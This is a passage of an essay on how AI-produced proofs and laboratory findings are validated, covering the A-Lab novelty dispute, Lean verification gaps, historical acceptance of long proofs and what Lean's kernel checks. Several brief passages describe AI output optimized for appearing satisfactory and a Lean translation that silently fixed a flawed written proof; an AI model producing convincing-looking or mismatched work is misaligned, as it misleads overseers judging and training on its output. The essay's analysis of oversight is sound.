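# Acting on AI-produced research that takes years to validate

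## What has to be settled before a research claim counts as knowledge

AI systems can now produce a mathematical proof or a batch of laboratory findings in hours or days, but specialists may need years to judge the work. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and it had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but cannot award the prize until at least two years after a refereed journal publishes the work, according to its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022).

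The validation lag is the time between a claim's release and the relevant research community's settled verdict on it. Different questions about a claim are usually settled at different times. On the day the Navier–Stokes result was announced, a computer program had already checked the proof, which gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). It was still unclear whether mathematicians at large could follow the argument or would build on it.

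### Five questions in one word

People who call a result "validated" may mean any of five things:

1. Is the claim correct?
2. Does it mean what readers take it to mean?
3. Is it new?
4. Does anyone understand why it holds?
5. Does the community rely on it? A result has reached community acceptance when specialists treat it as established and build on it without re-checking it.

The single word "knowledge" worked well enough when the questions about a research claim tended to be settled together. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that progress on one goal of mathematics used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem might develop a technique along the way, and a community would form around it, train students and write textbooks. Ma (2026) adds in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that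 a plausible paper used to take expertise, labor and time, and this effort kept out a good deal of unreliable work. AI has made papers easy to write without making them equally easy to check.

Tao reaches a similar list by starting with a flawed goal, "solve as many problems as possible," and fixing it in steps. That goal invites wrong solutions, so he adds verification. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so he adds clear communication. A clear proof may still go unused, so he adds digestion and acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally canonicalization, the slow work of putting the result into textbooks in its proper form. He has no separate stage for novelty because he starts from unsolved problems, but novelty causes a great deal of trouble in laboratory science.

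### A cubic inequality and a robot laboratory

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, wrote a bad proof of a true claim and asked ChatGPT-6 to turn it into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The claim was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. This is true because p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither factor is negative on that range. The bad proof put the square on the wrong factor, giving (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT-6 returned code with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

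So the theorem is correct but the written proof is wrong, and anyone who took Lean's acceptance to mean that the written proof was correct would misunderstand what Lean had checked. The theorem also isn't new. It is a school exercise that any algebra student can understand, and probably nobody's research depends on it.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of gap in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, so the Lean theorem is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The main theorem stands because Lean checked it, but human readers still have to check the argument printed in the paper.

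Problems with the laboratory result took longer to emerge. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure each product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of scattered X-rays that can be used to identify the crystal. Machine-learning models then assess whether the target compound has formed. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

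Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 products, including two added through human intervention, and concluded that none was new. Much of the trouble came from disorder, which occurs in many crystals when two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets represents compounds only in ordered arrangements, so a known disordered compound can be mistaken for a new ordered one, and researchers cannot always tell the two apart from X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

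The A-Lab team answered in the journal in January 2026, nearly 26 months after publication. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team had re-read the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 claimed successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), counts a synthesis as successful if it yields the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form.

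That definition explains part of the dispute. Two chemists can agree on what the powder is but disagree on whether the claim is correct, because one counts the disordered form as the target and the other counts it as a known material. Leeman and colleagues also found that mixtures of known compounds fitted some patterns better, whereas the A-Lab team maintain that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted well without the target. They did concede the point about novelty in their correction.

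The A-Lab team's understanding also lagged, since they saw no clear correlation between a compound's computed stability and whether the robots made it. Other scientists still relied on the claim of 41 novel compounds. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review from January 2026, repeats it nearly two years after the critique, and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats it in February 2026, a month after the correction.

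In another case like the A-Lab's, a compound that Microsoft presented as a novel prediction of its MatterGen tool was already in the tool's training dataset, according to Juelsholt (2026), *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*.

### What the usual checks can answer

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before any journal has reviewed it. Posting it settles none of the five questions, though the date later helps establish who was first. Server moderators filter some submissions. According to Ma, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began in October 2025 to require that survey articles pass peer review before being posted, because AI had made it quick to write papers without new results.

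In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to referees, usually unpaid specialists in the field, who advise on whether to publish it. They look mainly at correctness and novelty, and may object if the writing is too unclear to follow. Ma points out that a referee can form a first view of novelty from an abstract, a figure and a knowledge of the field. Judging whether the evidence supports the claims takes most of the work, because the referee has to trace the whole argument. Referees can misjudge even novelty, as happened when the A-Lab paper passed peer review at *Nature* with its claim of novelty intact.

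People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as code in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every logical step. Proof assistants rely on a definition of proof that Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Checking this requires no taste or expertise, so a machine can do it.

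This checking, called formal verification, settles whether the theorem is correct as coded. Tao writes that correctness then "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". People still have to confirm that the coded theorem is the one they have in mind. Formal verification also doesn't settle whether the result is new or whether people understand it. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) presents a philosophical argument that formal correctness alone does not give a proof its value as a source of knowledge. Some formal proofs may offer a different kind of understanding from the one mathematicians usually seek, but that would show only that proofs can be valuable in more than one way.

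Outside mathematics no such check exists. The nearest thing is replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether its finding holds. Reproduction, which means rerunning a study's analysis with its original data and code, is a weaker test of correctness because it can expose a slip in the analysis but not a bad sample. The A-Lab correction was closer to a reproduction, because it was based on re-reading old measurements and reported no new syntheses.

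Retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published finding by its authors or publisher. It usually marks the finding as incorrect, often long after publication, so that people stop relying on it. *Nature* instead issued a correction to the A-Lab paper, a milder remedy that amends the text but leaves the paper in place.

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose recording such checks on an eight-level ladder that runs from a note on a paper's relevance, through a check of a single step or figure, to reproduction, replication and finally successful use by others. At each level, a checker can make only a limited statement, such as "I checked this component", so that many shallow endorsements cannot outweigh one thorough audit. They concede that different kinds of work, for example proof checking and causal inference, need different standards.

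There is no separate test for whether a research community has accepted a claim, so acceptance has to be judged by what specialists do. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, looks at publications by independent researchers, conferences and awards. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a formal certificate settles whether a mathematical statement is true, but acceptance decides "whether it is yet mathematics".

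### Overseeing an AI system's research

Oversight of AI means people judging an AI system's work in order to decide whether to use it, correct it or train on it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes a small-scale example from his daily work. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising AI argument, then reads it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as settling whether the argument is correct.

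Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If a test takes five minutes, one machine running around the clock produces about 105,000 results in a year, and the developer can correct a fault before anyone has built on it. If the test takes two years, the developer may have retrained the model many times or replaced it by the time the result arrives. Meanwhile the developer has to score something, and the easiest thing to score is how convincing the output looks. That is a poor substitute because, according to Tao, generative AI already optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory answer.

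The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, using its own analysis of each X-ray pattern to determine whether to try another recipe. Human specialists later reached different conclusions from some of the same patterns. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the project, conceded that a person could analyze the samples better.

Better automated checkers would shorten some of these waits. Zong and Zhang argue that people would still have to be involved, because someone must take responsibility for what enters the shared scientific record and be able to contest the evidence for it.

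### Who has to decide, and what they stand to lose

Several institutions have to act before all five answers are in, and their risks differ.

| Institution | Decision | Cost of acting too early | Cost of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Whether to publish | An error enters the literature under the journal's name | Others build on an unrefereed version |
| Prize committee | Whom to honor | Money and credit go to a flawed or borrowed solution | The solver may die before the award |
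| Hiring committee | Whom to employ or promote | A post goes to someone whose results fail | A strong candidate leaves the field |
| Funder | What to pay for next | Grants follow a false lead | A sound lead lies idle |
| Regulator | Whether to allow a product or practice | People come to harm | People go without something that works |
| AI developer | Whether to use an output or train on it | Training reinforces the error | The model learns nothing from good work |

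A prize committee is best placed to wait, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its Millennium Prizes address most of the five questions. For correctness, they require refereed publication and two years of scrutiny. For meaning, they require the solution to answer the official description of the problem. To judge novelty, the institute looks for earlier work on which the solution crucially depends. General acceptance is a separate condition. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) names "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" alongside correctness as a principle behind the rules, although the rules do not mention understanding by name. The update was issued two weeks after the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it added that the institute still valued an unhurried evaluation.

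Hiring committees work to deadlines and have long used new theorems to measure merit. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving status, pay and promotions to people who fill important gaps in understanding, even where an AI has already proved the theorem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* recounts that he withdrew the idea within hours, reasoning that mathematicians would find it much harder to agree on who had filled a gap than on who had proved a theorem.

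## How long mathematicians take to accept a long proof

Mathematicians took years to judge some important proofs long before AI wrote any. Of six famous proofs by people, specialists accepted one within about two years, may have taken 21 years to accept another, and still dispute a third after 14 years. These cases are an institution's best guide to how long acceptance can take, and they give some idea of what delays it.

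### How to date acceptance

Mathematicians usually accept a proof without any announcement, and the signs are that specialists cite the theorem without adding "if the proof is correct" and that no expert whom the others take seriously still has an unresolved objection. Journal publication is a poor guide to acceptance. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is accepted although it never appeared in a journal, while most number theorists do not accept Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which was published in one.

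Most specialists who accept a long proof have not checked it themselves but trust a few colleagues who have. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya calls this a "fragile web of trust" in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026). O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argues that anyone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Proofs are now often so complex that their authors have to do this in person, according to Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*.

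### Wiles and Perelman

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. The manuscript ran to about 200 pages, and the journal that received it divided the chapters among six referees. One of them, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer sending Wiles questions, and by September one had exposed a step Wiles could not justify. Wiles admitted the gap publicly in December and found a way around it in September 1994 with Richard Taylor, a former student. The repaired proof circulated that October and appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995. It is 129 pages long (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*).

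Specialists accepted the repaired proof within about seven months. Refereeing worked well here because an expert read the proof line by line and the author answered every question. A formal proof came 31 years later, when nobody was waiting for it. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote it in 11 days in 2026.

The Poincaré conjecture is that a closed three-dimensional space can be deformed into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman posted three preprints, totaling 68 pages, between November 2002 and July 2003. They completed a program that Richard Hamilton had begun in 1982, based on an equation under which the curvature of a space evens out much as heat does in metal. Perelman lectured on the work in the United States in spring 2003 and answered technical questions, but left many steps for readers to fill in.

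Three pairs of mathematicians filled in the details of Perelman's proof. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott put their notes online as they went, while Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian, wrote book-length accounts. The three accounts ran from about 200 to nearly 500 pages, three to seven times the length of the original. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements, but all of them could be fixed with Perelman's own methods. All three accounts were available by the summer of 2006. That August, just under four years after Perelman posted the first paper, the International Mathematical Union awarded a Fields Medal to Perelman, who declined it.

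### Proofs that rest on computer calculations

The four color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976 and published it in 1977. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions and argued that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of the arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. Few readers wanted to work through the hundreds of pages of diagrams that Appel and Haken had checked by hand.

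In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student who worked through part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem, found an error. Appel and Haken repaired it and published a corrected version as a book in 1989. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up trying to read the original proof and published their own in 1997, using 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. 1997 is a late date for acceptance, since many mathematicians had accepted the theorem in the 1970s, but by 1997 specialists had a second proof that they could check with their own programs.

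Thomas Hales had a harder time with the Kepler conjecture. It states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales describes how a false claim had already soured the area. Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to steps in it. When Hales and Sam Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, Hales hoped for quick publication.

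Their argument reduces the problem to a single ball and its neighbors. It encodes each possible arrangement of neighbors as a graph, uses a computer to list every graph that a counterexample could have, and rules them out one at a time. The full proof is about 300 pages of text and three computer programs, one of which has to prove roughly 1,000 inequalities.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and they worked for years before stopping from exhaustion. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported in 2003 that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in 2006. The editors also adopted a policy under which referees of computer-assisted proofs examine how the authors guarded against error instead of checking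 the computer part line by line.

Hales had started looking for an alternative to refereeing. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). The project finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code, and removed the remaining doubt about the theorem. It did not verify the 1998 text, however, because Hales had replaced the way the proof divides up space, and the inequalities in the formal version are entirely different from the originals. Nobody ever finished the check of the 1998 proof that the referees had abandoned, which was no longer needed once the formal proof was complete.

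### A theorem in use before its proof was complete

Finite groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are their building blocks, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem places every finite simple group in one of several infinite families, apart from 26 exceptions. About 100 authors proved it in pieces, across some 500 papers totaling well over 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, declared the classification complete in the early 1980s.

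The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was incomplete because one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on an unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages that specialists came to realize Geoffrey Mason had not finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved the case from scratch and published it in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

Other mathematicians cited the theorem throughout those two decades. Some marked the results that depended on it, and a few, including Jean-Pierre Serre, objected publicly that the proof had a gap, but most kept citing it as before. This did little damage because the list of groups turned out to be right, but it shows that mathematicians can accept a theorem before a complete proof exists. An outsider who judged by citations in 1990 would have thought the proof was finished.

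### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Sometimes d is smaller, as for 1 + 8 = 9, where d is 6. The conjecture is that for any ε greater than 0, only finitely many triples have c larger than d^(1 + ε).

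Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released a proof of about 500 pages in August 2012. It relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which Mochizuki had developed and which specialists in neighboring fields could not read. The number theorist Ivan Fesenko started reading the papers at once and found them "impossible to understand", according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. At a workshop in Oxford in December 2015, two of Mochizuki's colleagues, Yuichiro Hoshi and Go Yamashita, presented much of the work. Both said they had checked all of it. Mochizuki did not attend but took questions over Skype, Scientific American reports.

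In a simplified version of the argument in *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), the proof takes two copies of a number system and joins them by the map that sends x to x to the power N. This map respects multiplication but not addition. With N = 2, for example, squaring each 1 and then adding gives 2, while adding 1 + 1 first and then squaring gives 4. The map also multiplies a measure of size called the height, h, by N. The theory is supposed to show that the height nevertheless stays the same up to a small error E. Then Nh is at most h + E, so h is at most E/(N − 1), and this limit on the height leads to the abc conjecture. The argument depends on whether the two heights can be compared in one system. That comparison is Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's third paper, which Mochizuki derives from Theorem 3.11.

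Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss this step and left convinced that it fails. They circulated a rebuttal and went public in August, the month Scholze received a Fields Medal, according to Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*. James Douglas Boyd, who later interviewed Mochizuki at length, offers an analogy in the comments on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025): a programmer avoids an error message by running the left side of an equation on one computer and the right side on another. In his analogy, Scholze and Stix got the error when they ran both sides on one machine.

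Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but was excluded from handling the papers. Few outsiders changed their minds about the proof after it was published.

By late 2026 there were at least four positions among people who had studied the proof:

- Mochizuki and several colleagues in Kyoto regard it as correct and build on it.
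- Scholze and, by most accounts, the majority of number theorists regard it as broken at Corollary 3.12.
- Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, maintains that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that the Scholze–Stix objection is wrong too, and that Joshi's own theory repairs the damage. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and the experts Woit consulted were pessimistic about it.
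- Kedlaya thinks that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix saw came from a miscommunication, and regards the matter as unresolved.

Kedlaya belongs to Project LANA at ZEN University in Japan, the most serious attempt to settle the dispute by formalization. The project began full work in September 2024 and stayed secret until March 2026. Its core team includes Hoshi, as well as Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the formalization of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. Hoshi spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others, but they still could not derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11, and he conceded that many of them felt "some insurmountable wall" there. An interim report in July 2026 left open whether the fault lies in the proof or in the team's understanding, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

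Mochizuki is writing Lean code for the same step with a separate group. In April 2026 the work was early in the first of five planned stages. Mochizuki considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. By his account, critics will not study the theory until they have some confidence that it is correct, but they can only gain that confidence by studying it.

That may have been true of many mathematicians in 2013, but LANA's members studied the theory under an expert from Mochizuki's side and stopped at the step that Scholze and Stix had singled out. This makes a real gap in the proof more likely, though it does not prove there is one.

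Lean may never be able to show that Mochizuki's argument for the abc conjecture fails, as the mathematician Timothy Chow explains in the comments on Woit's post. A complete formal proof by Mochizuki's route would end the dispute, but if nobody produces one, a defender can always blame the people who tried. Only a disproof of the abc conjecture would show that the argument cannot work, and hardly anyone expects the conjecture to be false.

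The abc conjecture may be settled by another route first. *Matematyk z Anthropic ogłosił, że rozwiązał kilka największych zagadek. Z pomocą Claude'a* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in December 2026 that he had solved several major problems in number theory with Claude's help, including the abc conjecture. On December 8, *Levent Alpöge* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the release consisted of 41 Lean files that state theorems but have placeholders where the proofs should be. If Lean accepts full proofs, the conjecture will be a theorem. Whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012 would remain a separate question, but fewer people would probably spend years on it.

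### What explains the differences

| Result | Length | Released | Published | Accepted | Main checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | June 1993; repaired October 1994 | May 1995 | 1995 (2 years; 7 months from repair) | Six referees |
| Poincaré conjecture | 68 pages | November 2002 to July 2003 | Never in a journal | 2006 (just under 4 years) | Three pairs of expositors |
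| Four color theorem | Hundreds of pages, plus computation | 1976 | 1977 | By 1997 (up to 21 years) | Schmidt; Robertson and coauthors |
| Kepler conjecture | 300 pages, plus three programs | August 1998 | 2005 in part, 2006 in full | 2014 (16 years) | Twelve referees, then Flyspeck |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 10,000 pages | Early 1980s | Last large case in 2004 | 1980s, about 20 years before the gap closed | The specialists who wrote it |
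| abc conjecture (Mochizuki) | About 500 pages | August 2012 | 2021 | Not accepted after 14 years | Kyoto colleagues, Scholze and Stix, LANA |

A proof's length explains little about how long mathematicians take to accept it. Perelman's 68 pages took longer to accept than Wiles's 129, and mathematicians relied on the longest proof of all before it was finished. How much work each page requires of a reader matters more, as does whether several people can share that work. Wiles's referees could each take a chapter. Hales makes the same point about Flyspeck, where once the team had fixed the statements of the lemmas, a formal proof of any one of them advanced the project, wherever it came from. Mathematicians can't divide the work this way in the abc dispute, because it is about one step that makes sense only to someone who has absorbed the rest of the proof.

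Unfamiliar methods slow acceptance mainly because fewer people can check the proof. Perelman's argument was startling, but geometers had worked on Hamilton's program for twenty years and could start reading at once. Mochizuki had worked alone for a long time, and almost nobody outside Kyoto had the background to follow him. There were plenty of experts on finite simple groups in 1980, but many had left the field by the time the quasithin gap had to be addressed, and the work was left to two people.

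Wiles and Perelman benefited from being willing to explain their proofs. Mochizuki's reluctance to travel probably caused years of delay, but LANA's experience suggests that better explanation would not have been enough. The author also has to be willing to admit errors. A mathematician commenting as DL on Woit's post describes pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. Typically the author resisted for a couple of days, agreed that there was a gap, spent a couple of months trying to fix it and then withdrew the claim. This is one anonymous person's experience, but it is close to what Wiles did and very different from what happened with abc.

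When many results depend on a theorem, mathematicians have more reason to repair its proof, but they can also be more reluctant to doubt it. So much relied on the classification of finite simple groups that closing a gap in the proof justified two volumes of work, but most people who used the theorem preferred to assume that the gap would close. Little else in mathematics depended on the Kepler conjecture, which may be why Hales had to organize the checking of his proof himself.

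Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as they are famous partly because they were slow. Ordinary papers move faster. A 2013 study of publishing delays by Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found an average of about a year from submission to publication in mathematics, compared with about nine months in chemistry and 18 in business and economics. An important paper can go much faster if experts already know the methods. Yitang Zhang submitted a proof about gaps between prime numbers to the *Annals* in April 2013, and the journal accepted it in about five weeks. Most of an ordinary delay is time in a queue, so a paper that took a year to appear was under scrutiny for much less than a year.

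### Whether survival over time is evidence

Mathematicians often trust an old theorem because it has stood for decades without anyone finding a mistake. That record is stronger evidence when more people have checked the proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one long proof in ten contains a serious error and that a careful reader notices such an error half the time. If five careful readers independently find nothing, the chance of an error falls from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent, whereas it stays at 10 percent if nobody reads the proof for fifty years.

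Readers also tend to skip the same steps. If half of all serious errors are in steps that everyone assumes are routine, no number of readers can bring the chance that a serious error remains below about 5 percent.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, described an error in his own work in a 2014 essay on the origins of univalent foundations, a program to rebuild mathematics in a form that computers can check. His paper from the early 1990s became a basis for the theory of motives, a branch of algebraic geometry. Several groups studied it in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing that a key lemma was wrong as stated. Voevodsky discovered the error while lecturing on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in 1999 and 2000. A weaker and more complicated lemma turned out to be enough, and the corrected work appeared in 2006.

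An older paper, which Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990, fared worse. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that its theorem was false, but he could not say where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. The theorem's survival for those 15 years was very weak evidence that it was true, because a counterexample was public and the experts had not worked out which side was right. Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author is hardly ever checked in detail if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

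The objection that many published proofs never get a close reading has some force, though nobody has good figures on how many. It is weakest for theorems whose proofs other people need to take apart. Three teams rewrote Perelman's argument, and later geometers reused its methods, which is much better evidence that the proof is correct than the passage of twenty years. Use of the theorem alone is weaker evidence, because someone who cites the statement may never read the proof. It can still expose a false statement, if a consequence contradicts something known, but it will rarely expose a bad proof of a true one. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four color theorem stood from 1879 until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method of recoloring fails. Nobody could have exposed the flaw by finding a map that needs five colors, because the theorem is true.

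A prize or hiring committee therefore learns more by asking who has independently written out the argument than by asking how old it is. Voevodsky went further and stopped relying on human readers to catch mistakes, using proof assistants instead.

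## What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Voevodsky's mistakes survived partly because his readers did not go through every step, as a proof assistant does. But a proof assistant checks only what is in the code, so anyone who relies on the result still has to find out what the code states and whether someone has run the check properly.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check a proof, Lean works out its type and compares that type with the statement to be proved.

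In Lean, a user can prove the statement "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" with the function `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. The function takes h, a proof of "A and B", and returns a pair containing the second half of h, which proves B, followed by the first half, which proves A. This pair proves "B and A", as the statement requires. If the user forgot to swap the halves, the pair would prove "A and B", and Lean would reject it.

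Such an expression is a proof term, and the small core of Lean that checks it is the kernel. Proof terms in research mathematics are far too long to write by hand. People and AI systems instead write short commands, such as one that simplifies both sides of an equation, and other parts of Lean turn these into a proof term. Those parts are large and may have bugs, but a bug normally produces a term that the kernel rejects. As long as the kernel works, a proof term can safely come from a careless or even dishonest source. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that this division between a trusted kernel and untrusted proof terms makes Lean a natural fit for AI.

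Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that has one.
- When a construction groups related objects together, the related objects become equal.

A Lean user can add axioms, including false ones, or type `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows both added axioms and any use of `sorry`.

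Other programs can check the same proof term. The best known are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO, 2026), which develops Lean, hosts a public site where anyone can submit a proof-checking program, or kernel. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

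In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They are whether the theorem in the code means the same as the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that nine days later the Lean community ran checks corresponding to all four questions on a claimed proof of the hypothesis.

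### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a properly formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

This slip would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the coder accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true, Fermat could have proved it, and Lean would accept the proof.

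An expert can read Buzzard's example in seconds. It uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, which are all defined in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Human experts have checked those definitions. Many research theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state.

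The classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete formal proof of it, which the company released in October 2026. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write under plans that people review. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. These include the definitions of the 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

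Buzzard considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Suppose the code's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list of finite simple groups, so the claim that the list is complete would be false, and nobody could prove it. This reasoning works less well for a definition that is too loose, because extra entries make a completeness claim easier to prove, and the proof alone would not reveal them.

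Another way to test a definition is to prove familiar facts about it. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, not yet including the Monster, and proved how many elements each has and that each is simple. Size alone does not identify a group, so Höhn separated two infinite families whose groups match in size by counting classes of elements that cancel out when applied twice. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's groups have the same structure as Höhn's, a mistake in one library could survive only if the other had an equivalent mistake.

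Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to check in this respect, even though its formal proof runs to 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and Claude agents wrote everything else. The agents had to define many advanced objects, but none of these definitions appears in the goal. A wrong definition could have stopped the agents from finishing the proof, but it could not have changed what they proved.

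A mathematician could rely on the code for Fermat's Last Theorem, but not for the general form of Ribet's theorem. Claude proved Ribet's theorem and several other deep results only in the special cases that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite these results as formal proofs of the general theorems.

### Does the code compile?

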